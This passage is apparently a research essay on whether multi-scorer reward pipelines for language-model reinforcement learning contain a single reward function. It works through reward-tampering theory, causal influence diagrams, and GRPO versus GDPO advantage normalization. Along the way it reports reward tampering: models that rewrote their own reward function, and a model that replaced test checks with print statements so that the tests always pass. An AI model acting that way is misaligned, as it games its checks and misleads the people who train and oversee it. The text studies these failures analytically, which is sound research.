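# Does a composite reward pipeline have a single reward function?

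## Background: the reward function as a node in a causal diagram

Reward tampering occurs when an AI agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough game-playing agent could use this bug to set a high score without playing well. Researchers who analyze reward tampering usually refer to "the reward function" in the singular. They draw it as one node in a causal diagram and ask whether the agent has a reason to influence that node.

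Representing the reward function as a single node is natural enough for a video game score. The rewards that now train language models tend to have more parts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes research agents trained on a composite reward, meaning one computed from the outputs of several separate scorers. One of these scorers is a second language model that grades each report criterion by criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grading model passes some of its criteria on to other scoring tools. It isn't obvious that a pipeline like this contains anything that corresponds to the single node, or, if it does, which parts make up the function and which only provide its inputs.

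### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that behaviour which earned a high reward becomes more likely. With a language model, the training system takes a prompt, samples one or more attempts at it (each attempt, including any reasoning and tool calls, is a rollout), gives every rollout a number, and changes the model's weights to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable. Then it repeats. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

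$$U(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\, r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model regarded as a probability distribution over responses. The second term penalises drift from a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The single letter $r$ stands for the reward. In the simplest case, $r$ is a checker that returns 1 if the final answer to a maths problem matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

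Even there, the single letter can cover more than one rule. In one of Clay and colleagues' toy tasks, the model has to produce a particular film quotation. The reward is 1 if the quotation appears anywhere in the output, and they add a length penalty because otherwise the model could get the reward by rambling. Nobody would object to calling the two rules together one function.

They also point out that when the whole response receives a single reward, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, in which an agent faces one situation, makes one choice and receives one payoff. This is convenient because the cleanest results about incentives concern a single decision.

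### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, its arrows run from causes to effects, and the arrows never form a loop. Decision analysts developed the older influence diagram to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds the requirement that the arrows reflect the real causal structure of the environment, and uses the resulting diagrams to predict the behaviour of systems trained to optimize an objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses causal influence diagrams to state its central problem.

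The nodes come in three types. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices. Utility nodes, often drawn as diamonds, are real numbers whose expected sum the agent tries to maximize. All other nodes are chance nodes, drawn as circles. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually dotted, and represents something the agent knows when it chooses. The policy can depend only on this information and its own randomness.

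*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer's utility is the students' test performance, which the decision affects both directly and through attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't know about it in advance, so no information link runs from illness to the decision. The lecturer does know the number of graduate students in the class, which also affects attendance, and the reviews of a recent paper, which affect nothing else in the diagram.

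An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable to a value from outside. Every chance and utility variable has a function that computes it from its parents and some random noise, and so does the decision once the agent has a policy. The intervention replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions unchanged. The arrows into $X$ then have no effect, but the arrows out of $X$ work as before. This differs from observing that $X = x$. Observing a full lecture hall is evidence that few students are ill. Filling the hall by $do(\text{attendance} = \text{full})$ may change the test results, but it doesn't change how many students are ill.

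### The test for an incentive

With interventions in hand one can say what it means for an agent to have a reason to influence something. Take a variable $X$ and an alternative decision $d$. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have taken under $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that results when $X$ takes this value while everything else follows from the decision the agent really made. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

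$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

for some $d$ and some set of observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$. In the lecturer's case: hold the lecture in person, but suppose that students turn up in the numbers an online lecture would have drawn. If the expected test results differ, the lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance. (The comparison passes the effect of a decision along one causal path and blocks it on the others, which makes it an instance of a path-specific effect.)

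We can get a first answer from the diagram without computing these expectations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) proves that a diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. The path is necessary because the two expectations are equal without it. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X_d$ is just $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, then changing $X$ doesn't change utility. To show that the path is sufficient, the paper takes an arbitrary diagram that has one and constructs functions for its nodes that make the expectations differ. Attendance meets this condition, but the paper reviews don't, and neither does student illness, because the decision has no effect on illness.

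The same paper applies the test to a system that picks posts to maximize clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions and the opinions influence the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence the opinions. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, the path through the user's opinions disappears, and the diagram no longer admits the incentive. Ward, Everitt and colleagues find a path of this sort wherever a human supplies the reward, since the human has to see the agent's behaviour before rating it. Giving the human a second AI system as an adviser does not remove the path. Reward tampering involves the same kind of path, running from the agent's actions to its reward through the reward function or the person behind it.

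*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *graph*, which has only the structure, from the *model*, which adds the probabilities. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $Y$ may depend on $X$, though in a given model it may not. A missing arrow means that $Y$ does not depend directly on $X$. So if the path is missing, no model on that graph has the incentive. If the path is there, the graph "admits" the incentive, which means only that some model on it has the incentive. The tampering paper gives a simple example of a path without an incentive, in which the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, so the agent can change it but has nothing to gain. The test also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

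The answer also depends on whether the diagram is accurate. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* (2021) has pairs of diagrams that agree on every probability under every policy but differ on which variables carry an incentive. Only the diagram with the full causal structure gives the correct result. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes this kind of analysis as descriptive because it derives the incentives from a given causal graph. Whoever draws the graph has therefore already decided whether the reward function is one node or several, and the theorem cannot correct that choice.

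The theorem covers a single choice, but a rollout with tool calls contains many. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes a standard workaround, which is to treat the whole policy as one decision. The analysis then can't attribute an incentive to any particular choice. For example, it could show that a coding agent has an incentive to influence the tests without showing whether that incentive applies to the file edits or the final answer.

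### Implemented and intended reward functions

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna gave the formal account of tampering that later work builds on, in a paper that first appeared in 2019 and was revised in 2021. They begin with a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$, and the next state depends only on these two. Each state comes with a reward $R_t$. The ordinary version has one reward function and assumes that maximizing it amounts to doing the task.

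Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. They split the reward function into a fixed template $R$ and a *reward parameter* $\Theta$, which determines which reward function is in force. This lets them write down two rewards for the same state:

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$$

The observed reward, on the left, is the number the agent actually receives. It depends on $\Theta_t$, the *implemented* reward function at time $t$. The intended reward, on the right, depends on $\Theta_*$, the *intended* reward function, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind. Since the template never changes, the paper usually calls $\Theta$ itself "the reward function".

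The implemented reward function can change from step to step, with its next value following a distribution $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$. This distribution depends on $\Theta_*$ because users who know what they want may correct the function, and on $A_t$ because the agent may influence it. An action $A_1$ can therefore affect the reward $R_2$ by two routes in the diagram. The agent can change the state of the world, which affects the reward through $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, or it can change the reward function itself, through $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. People mostly care about states of the world and seldom about $\Theta_2$ for its own sake, so designers would like the agent to use only the first route, but an agent that simply maximizes observed reward has no reason to prefer it.

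All this assumes the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. The paper models agents that learn while deployed, and says many of the results should carry over "in some form" to training on data gathered beforehand.

### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. In the version with a modifiable reward function, the observed reward is

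$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The two parameters are tiles on the grid. When the agent steps on one, that parameter's value flips between $-1$ and $+1$. Another tile is the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. At the start the parameters are wrong, so the agent gets its reward for rocks.

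An agent that maximizes observed reward does best by setting both parameters to $+1$ and collecting everything. If one diamond and two rocks end up in the goal area, the observed reward is 3, but the intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$.

Everitt and colleagues classify this as tampering by reference to *intended-RF conditions* (RF is short for reward function), under which the designers hope that the implemented function will come to match the intended one. In the gridworld, the two conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the parameter tiles. *Reward function tampering* means influencing the implemented reward function by causing an intended-RF condition to fail. An agent that leaves the tiles alone but takes a detour to avoid being corrected is therefore also tampering. This part of the definition is probably less intuitive. It covers cases in which an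 agent interferes with the feedback that trains a reward function without touching the function's code.

There is some evidence that language models can rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models went on to rewrite their reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in under one percent of cases in held-out environments, after a curriculum that ordinary training may never resemble, so it is weak evidence about how often to expect the behaviour. But neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor harmlessness training eliminated it.

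*Input tampering* corrupts the information the reward function receives without changing the function itself. In the gridworld version, the agent and the reward function both receive a view of only four tiles near the agent, and the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles add fakes to the view. Stepping on one of them adds a fake diamond that moves with the agent, which Everitt and colleagues compare to a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, where the reward function still counts the diamonds in view.

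The observation is $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where the new parameter $\Theta^O_t$ determines how task-relevant facts appear in the observation. The path to worry about is now $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. Some variation in $\Theta^O_t$ is harmless, since an agent with a camera has to be able to turn it. Input tampering occurs when the agent moves the relationship between facts and observation outside the range the designers intended, so this definition also depends on their intentions.

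Both kinds of tampering differ from ordinary gaming of a badly written reward function, in which the agent goes to a useless state that the function happens to reward highly. In ordinary gaming, the agent changes neither the function nor the information the function receives about the world. Everitt and colleagues classify input tampering as a type of gaming, but they don't count ordinary gaming as reward tampering.

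The two problems have different remedies. Against reward function tampering, one of their proposals is that the agent should judge future states by its *current* reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing later ones. This doesn't solve the problem of fake diamonds, because the current function rewards them as much as real ones. Against input tampering they suggest, among other things, rewards that depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so that the function can take account of how the agent came by its observations. This is not a general defence against replacing the function, because the old function can't penalize anything once a new one is in force.

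### Two assumptions behind the definitions

Everitt and colleagues describe the implemented reward function as "an object with a well-defined input-output behavior" that turns information about the state into a real number. They also use this description to distinguish the function from the mapping that turns facts about the task into its input. The function takes a concrete string of bits and can be queried as often as one likes, whereas the mapping takes a state of the world and is much harder to query. The gridworld's reward function fits the description because it computes a number from the counts and the two parameters. In a pipeline of several scorers, somebody has to say what the input is, at what point the output appears, and whether the same input always gives the same output.

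They also say that the definition of tampering depends on "how part of the environment is interpreted as an implemented reward function", and that reward function tampering therefore cannot be determined in a standard Markov decision process. Suppose we fold the gridworld's reward parameters into the state, so that the new state is $S'_t = (S_t, \Theta_t)$ and the new reward function is $R'(S'_t) = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Every action has the same consequences as before, and every reward is the same number. But $R'$ never changes, and the parameter tiles are now just a feature of the board, like a pinball target that doubles the points, so an agent that steps on them is playing well rather than tampering.

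Training code also leaves open what to count as part of the reward function. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model with write access to its evaluation environment replaces the checks in a test function with print statements, so the test always passes. The paper treats the test function as part of the environment and uses $R$ for a separate reward function, so under this division the model has corrupted an input to $R$. If the tests were counted as part of $R$, the same edit would be reward function tampering.

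## From separate scores to one training signal

Identifying a pipeline's reward function means identifying its output, and three stages produce a number that might qualify. Each scorer returns a score for the rollout. The aggregator combines the scores into a reward. The training algorithm then compares rollouts and produces an advantage, which multiplies the update to the model's weights. "The reward" usually means the combined number. Most pipelines compute it, but a training method that NVIDIA researchers published in January 2026 does not.

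### What the scorers read and return

*DEEPRUBRIC* describes four scorers for its research agent that have little in common. The rubric judge, a language model that grades the reports, receives the user's question, the agent's report and one criterion at a time, plus supporting evidence if the criterion is factual. It returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the training system divides by 4. A rubric has seven criteria on average, and the rubric score is the mean of the results, weighted by each criterion's importance.

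The format rule only checks markup. It gives 0.5 for a properly tagged answer, 0.2 for inline citations, 0.2 for reasoning blocks and 0.1 for at least one valid tool call. The search scorer divides the number of tool calls by six and caps the result at 1, regardless of what the agent searched for. The citation scorer works in several steps. It splits the report into claims, and the judge model rates whether the cited passages support each claim (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether they are relevant to it (1 or 0). If a claim has no citation, the judge model checks whether it needed one. These judgments make up 60% of the citation score. The other 40% depends on more formal properties, such as whether the agent retrieved the cited sources and how evenly the citations are spread across the text.

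Some scorers need more than the agent's output. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, train coding models on a reward with seven parts. One part measures how closely the program's structure resembles that of a reference solution, and another compares the two programs' running times. Running times vary a little, so the same program may get a different score when it is run again.

### A coding task with four scorers and a penalty

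Take a coding agent that has to fix a bug in a repository. It reads files, edits the code, runs some tests and finishes with a message to the user. Suppose that the training system then scores the rollout with these parts:

| Part | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Format rule $F$ | the markup of the output | 0 or 1 |
| Tests $T$ | the changed code, by running it | 0 or 1 |
| Rubric judge $J$ | the final message, the code change and the test log | 0 to 1 |
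| Reward model $M$ | the final message | 0 to 1 |
| Length penalty $P$ | the number of tokens $L$ | 0 to 0.2 |

The aggregator is

$$r = F\,(0.5\,T + 0.3\,J + 0.2\,M) - P, \qquad P = 0.2 \times \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{L - 8000}{8000},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. There is no penalty up to 8,000 tokens, and the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.2 at 16,000. For a rollout with correct format, passing tests, a judge score of 0.6, a reward-model score of 0.5 and 12,000 tokens,

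$$r = 1 \times (0.5 + 0.18 + 0.10) - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.78 - 0.10 = 0.68$$

The format rule acts as a gate. If $F = 0$, the scores from the tests, judge and reward model don't affect the reward, which is just $-P$, or $-0.10$ for this rollout. The length penalty still applies because it is outside the gate.

How much each part matters depends on more than its coefficient. A failing test lowers the reward by 0.5 through $T$, but the judge also reads the test log. If the failure leads the judge to lower its score from 0.6 to 0.3, the reward falls by another 0.09. The reward model reads only the final message, so the agent can earn up to 0.2 by writing a good message about bad code.

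### How aggregators differ

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) separates the evaluator, which scores a response on each criterion, from the aggregator, which turns those scores into feedback. The aggregator may return a single number, a vector or a preference between responses. The systems the survey lists use weighted sums, products over reasoning steps, weights that account for correlations between criteria, and learned aggregation rules.

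A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine the scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives its rubric score a weight of 0.5, format and citations 0.2 each, and search 0.1. A high score on one part can therefore make up for a low score on another. A report that met none of the rubric's criteria but scored perfectly on everything else would get 0.5, the same as a report that met every criterion and scored zero on everything else. The parts also overlap, since the agent's first tool call raises both the format score and the search score, adding about 0.037 to the total.

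Hu and colleagues' coding reward is also a weighted sum, though some of its parts depend on others. A program earns 0.05 for correct formatting, 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing all the tests, and each step from syntax onwards requires the one before. It can earn up to another 0.30 for similarity to the reference solution and, if it passes all the tests, up to 0.20 for speed. The similarity measure ignores variable names and literal values, so a copy of the reference solution with one wrong constant could fail the tests and still earn 0.70 out of a possible 1.50.

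Kuaishou's GameMind Lab wanted to rule out this kind of compensation. Its *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for characters in games that is the minimum of three checks, each worth 0 or 1:

- The response must follow the formatting rules.
- The spoken part must have between 1 and 100 characters.
- No sentence may be too similar to one of the character's earlier sentences.

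With binary checks, the minimum is 1 if the response passes all three and 0 otherwise. The lab calls this a "no-shortcut" mechanism. But the similarity check skips sentences of fewer than five characters, and a response with no sentences left to compare passes automatically. A character that answered everything with "Yes." would therefore pass both the length and similarity checks.

Gates are common where one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They first tried to prioritise correctness by lowering the weight on the length reward. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses ran over the limit, and the change was clear only at 0.25. So a weight of 0.5 on an easy reward may not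 make it half as important. They then added a gate, giving the length reward only for correct answers. With the standard training algorithm, the share of overlong responses on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. Adjusting the weight also had more predictable effects with the gate in place.

A gate can also guard against two failures at once. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to caption images and scores each caption for accuracy, completeness and language. The language score counts only if the caption's length, relative to a reference caption, falls within a set range. The lower limit keeps a model from raising its accuracy by leaving things out, and the upper limit keeps it from raising its completeness by rambling.

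Penalties are useful against tricks the developers have already seen. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) work on medical multiple-choice questions, where some models state the answer in the reasoning section without reasoning. Their aggregator subtracts a penalty if the reasoning section is too similar to phrases like "the correct answer is", and another if the model writes too much before that section starts.

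Developers also have to decide what reward to give when a scorer fails. In Zhao, Zu and colleagues' (2026) *Writer-R1*, a judge scores a piece of writing on several dimensions, and the reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible total. The system discards impossible scores, such as negative ones, and uses the remaining dimensions. If the scoring call fails or no valid score remains, the reward is 0.4.

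Zhao and colleagues note that this fallback is separate from the assessment of quality, but the training algorithm treats it like any other reward. When the call fails, a text that would have scored 0.8 gets half that reward, and one that would have scored 0.2 gets double. The reward therefore depends on whether the call succeeds, as well as on the text and the rubric. If some kinds of writing made the judge fail more often, training would encourage or discourage them for that reason alone, depending on whether typical scores were below or above 0.4.

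### Comparing rollouts within a group

The training algorithm has to compare a rollout's reward with what the model usually gets on the task. A reward of 0.68 should make the rollout more likely if the model usually gets 0.4, and less likely if it usually gets 0.9. To make this comparison, Bin Tarek and Beheshti train a second network to predict the reward and subtract its prediction from the actual reward.

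Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DEEPRUBRIC* and KuaiRP both use, does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ applies to every token in rollout $i$. Suppose the coding rollout with reward 0.68 is in a group whose other rewards are 0.23, 0.45 and 0.80. The mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so its advantage is about $+0.55$. If the other three rewards are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.93, the same rollout has an advantage of about $-1.43$. Training makes the rollout more likely in the first group and less likely in the second, although its own scores are the same in both.

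Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences. With only two rollouts, the advantages are $+0.71$ and $-0.71$ whenever the rewards differ. Each reward lies half the difference away from the mean, and the standard deviation is the difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so the difference cancels. Rewards of 0.68 and 0.23 produce the same advantages as 0.68 and 0.67.

A failed scoring call can therefore have a large effect. *Writer-R1* samples eight responses per prompt and normalizes their rewards in the same way. If seven responses got 0.7 and the eighth got the fallback of 0.4, the eighth would have an advantage of around $-2.5$. If the other seven got 0.3 instead, its advantage would be around $+2.5$. If the call had succeeded and returned the same score as the others, the system would have discarded the group and sampled again, because identical rewards provide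 no preferences to learn from.

A rollout's advantage also depends on how the scorers vary together. Hu and colleagues point out that the variance of a summed reward equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts. If two parts tend to rise and fall together, the standard deviation is larger, so the same lead over the group average gives a smaller advantage. In the coding example, the judge reads the test log, so $T$ and $J$ probably move together.

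GRPO uses only the combined reward. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn symbolic music into programs, notes that GRPO assumes a single number for each output, so developers with several rewards must first combine them. Ye and colleagues prove that if the other rollouts in the group stay fixed, a rollout's advantage depends on its separate rewards only through their sum.

### Normalizing each reward first

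Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that this loses too much information. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), reverses the order of the two steps. It normalizes each reward within the group first, and only then adds the results:

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\mathrm{std}(r^{(k)})}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k\, A_i^{(k)}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th reward of rollout $i$, and $w_k$ is its weight. A final step rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

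Their basic example has two rollouts and two binary rewards of equal weight. These are the possible cases, before batch scaling:

| Rewards of the first rollout | Rewards of the second rollout | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
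| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the two rollouts have identical rewards, both GDPO and GRPO give zero. When the second rollout earns both rewards and the first earns neither, each reward contributes $\pm 0.71$ under GDPO, for a total of $\pm 1.41$. GRPO adds the rewards first, giving totals of 0 and 2, which it treats the same as 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues think that winning on both rewards should produce a stronger signal than winning on one.

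The last row shows a limit of GDPO. The rollouts succeed at different things, but their advantages are still zero because the two contributions cancel. The same thing happens in an example where Liu and colleagues say GDPO would yield non-zero advantages and GRPO would yield zeros. Three rollouts have rewards (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each criterion separately gives non-zero values, but with equal weights these are exact opposites, so they sum to zero.

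In other cases, GDPO does give different advantages to rollouts with equal totals. Suppose four rollouts have rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) on the first criterion and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the second. The first three rollouts all have a total of 1, and GRPO gives each of them $+0.50$. GDPO gives the first $+0.63$ and the next two $+0.37$, because fewer rollouts in this group satisfy the first criterion, so satisfying it raises the advantage more.

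### The coding example under GDPO

Applying GDPO to the coding reward first requires a decision about what the separate rewards are. The formula multiplies the scores by $F$, so they are not yet a plain sum. One natural choice is to multiply out the bracket:

$$r = 0.5\,(FT) + 0.3\,(FJ) + 0.2\,(FM) - 0.2\,C$$

where $C$ is the clipped fraction in the length penalty. GDPO would then normalize $FT$, $FJ$, $FM$ and $C$ separately and use the coefficients as weights.

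How we write the formula for $r$ matters under GDPO but not under GRPO, as long as it gives the same $r$. Suppose we enter the penalty $P = 0.2\,C$ as a reward with a weight of $-1$. The factor of 0.2 cancels when GDPO divides by the standard deviation, so the length penalty has a weight of 1, twice that of the tests, even though $r$ hasn't changed.

Real systems have to make such choices. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small reward for putting the answer in a box. It adds this reward to one of its two main rewards and normalizes the sum. It could also have normalized the small reward separately, which would have given different advantages.

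GDPO can even disagree with GRPO about which rollout is better. Compare the rollout from before with one that fails the tests but is very slightly better in other respects:

| | Tests | Judge | Reward model | Tokens | $r$ | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rollout | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 12,000 | 0.68 | +0.71 | −0.14 |
| Second rollout | 0 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 11,000 | 0.23 | −0.71 | +0.14 |

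With two rollouts, GDPO turns any difference in a reward into advantages of $\pm 0.71$, however small the difference is. The first rollout scores higher on tests, which have a weight of 0.5, and lower on the judge, the reward model and length, whose weights add up to 0.7. Its combined advantage is therefore $0.71 \times (0.5 - 0.7) = -0.14$. Batch scaling changes its size but not its sign, because the advantages in every group add up to zero.

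This is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues use four rollouts per prompt for tool calling and sixteen for maths and code, and in larger groups one rollout would have to come out near the wrong end on several scores at once. But inflating small differences is a general feature of the method. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect weights each reward by $w_k / \sigma_k(x)$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the reward's standard deviation within the group for prompt $x$. A reward that hardly varies gets a large weight. (One that doesn't vary at all contributes nothing.)

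They add that this matters mainly for continuous rewards. In a group of four, a binary reward that varies at all has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.58, so its effective weight stays about the same. Judge scores can be much closer together. If the standard deviation on some prompt in the coding example were 0.05 for the judge's scores and 0.5 for the test results, the effective weights would be $0.3/0.05 = 6$ for the judge and $0.5/0.5 = 1$ for the tests.

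### Measured results

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, maths and code. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
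| | over 4,000 tokens | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | over 4,000 tokens | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B, two rewards | tests passed | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| | programs with bugs | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. GDPO's largest gain over GRPO is 6.3 points on AIME, for the smallest DeepSeek model. Neither method made that model better at AIME than it was before training. Both made its answers much shorter, but GRPO lost accuracy in doing so, while GDPO lost almost none.

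The paper slightly overstates its results when it describes GDPO as consistently better in all settings. GRPO is slightly more accurate in several of the maths comparisons. For example, a Qwen3 model scores 85.2% with GRPO and 84.3% with GDPO on AMC, another competition. With three coding rewards, models trained with the two methods pass about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO write shorter responses with fewer bugs.

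Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler change, which keeps the summed reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 2 then give advantages of $\pm 1.0$, and totals of 0 and 1 give $\pm 0.5$, so this version also keeps the distinction that GRPO loses. But its accuracy on tool calling was 29.3%, a little below GRPO's, and 0% of its outputs followed the required format.

Other groups have found smaller or less regular differences. Hu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on their seven-part coding reward, averaging the results over four benchmarks. The two methods were within 0.2 points of each other for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion GDPO led by 48.9% to 47.3%. Hu and colleagues' own method keeps the summed reward and changes only the denominator, where it uses the correlations between rewards so that a reward with a large scale doesn't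 dominate. It did better than both GRPO and GDPO at every size, reaching 51.5% for the largest model, so at least on this task, better training did not require giving up the sum.

The case for separate normalization is stronger when the rewards have very different scales. Joarder and colleagues reward a model for agreement between its sampled answers, which ranges from 0 to 1, and for confidence in its own tokens, which has a different scale. When they combined the rewards before normalizing, accuracy fell. The confidence reward had roughly ten times as much effect on the gradient, and the agreement reward had almost no influence.

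### Whether a scalar reward remains

Switching between the two methods can take one changed line of configuration, with the scorers and their weights left the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select GDPO in the training library TRL by setting the aggregation option to "normalize_then_sum" and listing the reward weights.

In GRPO, each rollout's scores determine a number $r$. One can call the rule that produces $r$ the reward function and treat the normalization as part of the learning algorithm. Dividing by the standard deviation makes some prompts count more than others, but all parts of the reward share the same denominator, so the developers' relative weights don't change.

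GDPO normalizes each score separately and then combines the normalized scores into an advantage, without computing a scalar reward $r$. Developers can still calculate $r$ and plot it during training, but the update doesn't use it. In the two-rollout coding example, the update favors the rollout with the lower $r$.

Olaleye and colleagues' result identifies a sense in which GDPO implicitly maximizes a scalar reward. If we hold the standard deviations fixed and leave out some details of the algorithm, the expected GDPO update is the gradient of an ordinary expected reward, the sum of the separate rewards with weights $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$. But these weights differ from prompt to prompt, and they change during training because the standard deviations come from the model's own rollouts. If the model became more consistent in what the judge scores, the judge's effective weight would rise without anyone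 changing a setting.

Effective weights can drift far from the ones developers chose. Olaleye and colleagues study a different way of combining rewards, which removes the correlations between the normalized rewards before adding them. In a maths experiment, they gave accuracy a weight of 1.0 and format a weight of 0.3. Because the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, removing it changed the weights on the normalized rewards to 2.94 for accuracy and $-2.01$ for format. The model then earned advantage for bad formatting, and its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. GDPO's effective weights can't become negative, since it only divides the chosen weights by positive numbers. Still, the experiment shows that a list of scorers and weights may be a poor guide to what a model learns unless one also knows the steps that follow.

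Under both GRPO and GDPO, a rollout's advantage depends on other rollouts, and in some pipelines this dependence starts before any normalization. Joarder and colleagues' agreement reward is the share of rollouts in the group that reach the same answer, so even this single scorer needs the whole group as input. In a group of seven, an answer gets $4/7$ if four rollouts reach it and $1/7$ if only one does. Under GRPO with ordinary scorers, the group enters only at the last step, and $r$ still depends only on the individual rollout. Under GDPO, the first single number a rollout receives is its advantage, which depends on every rollout in the batch after batch scaling.

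## When several scorers can be drawn as one node

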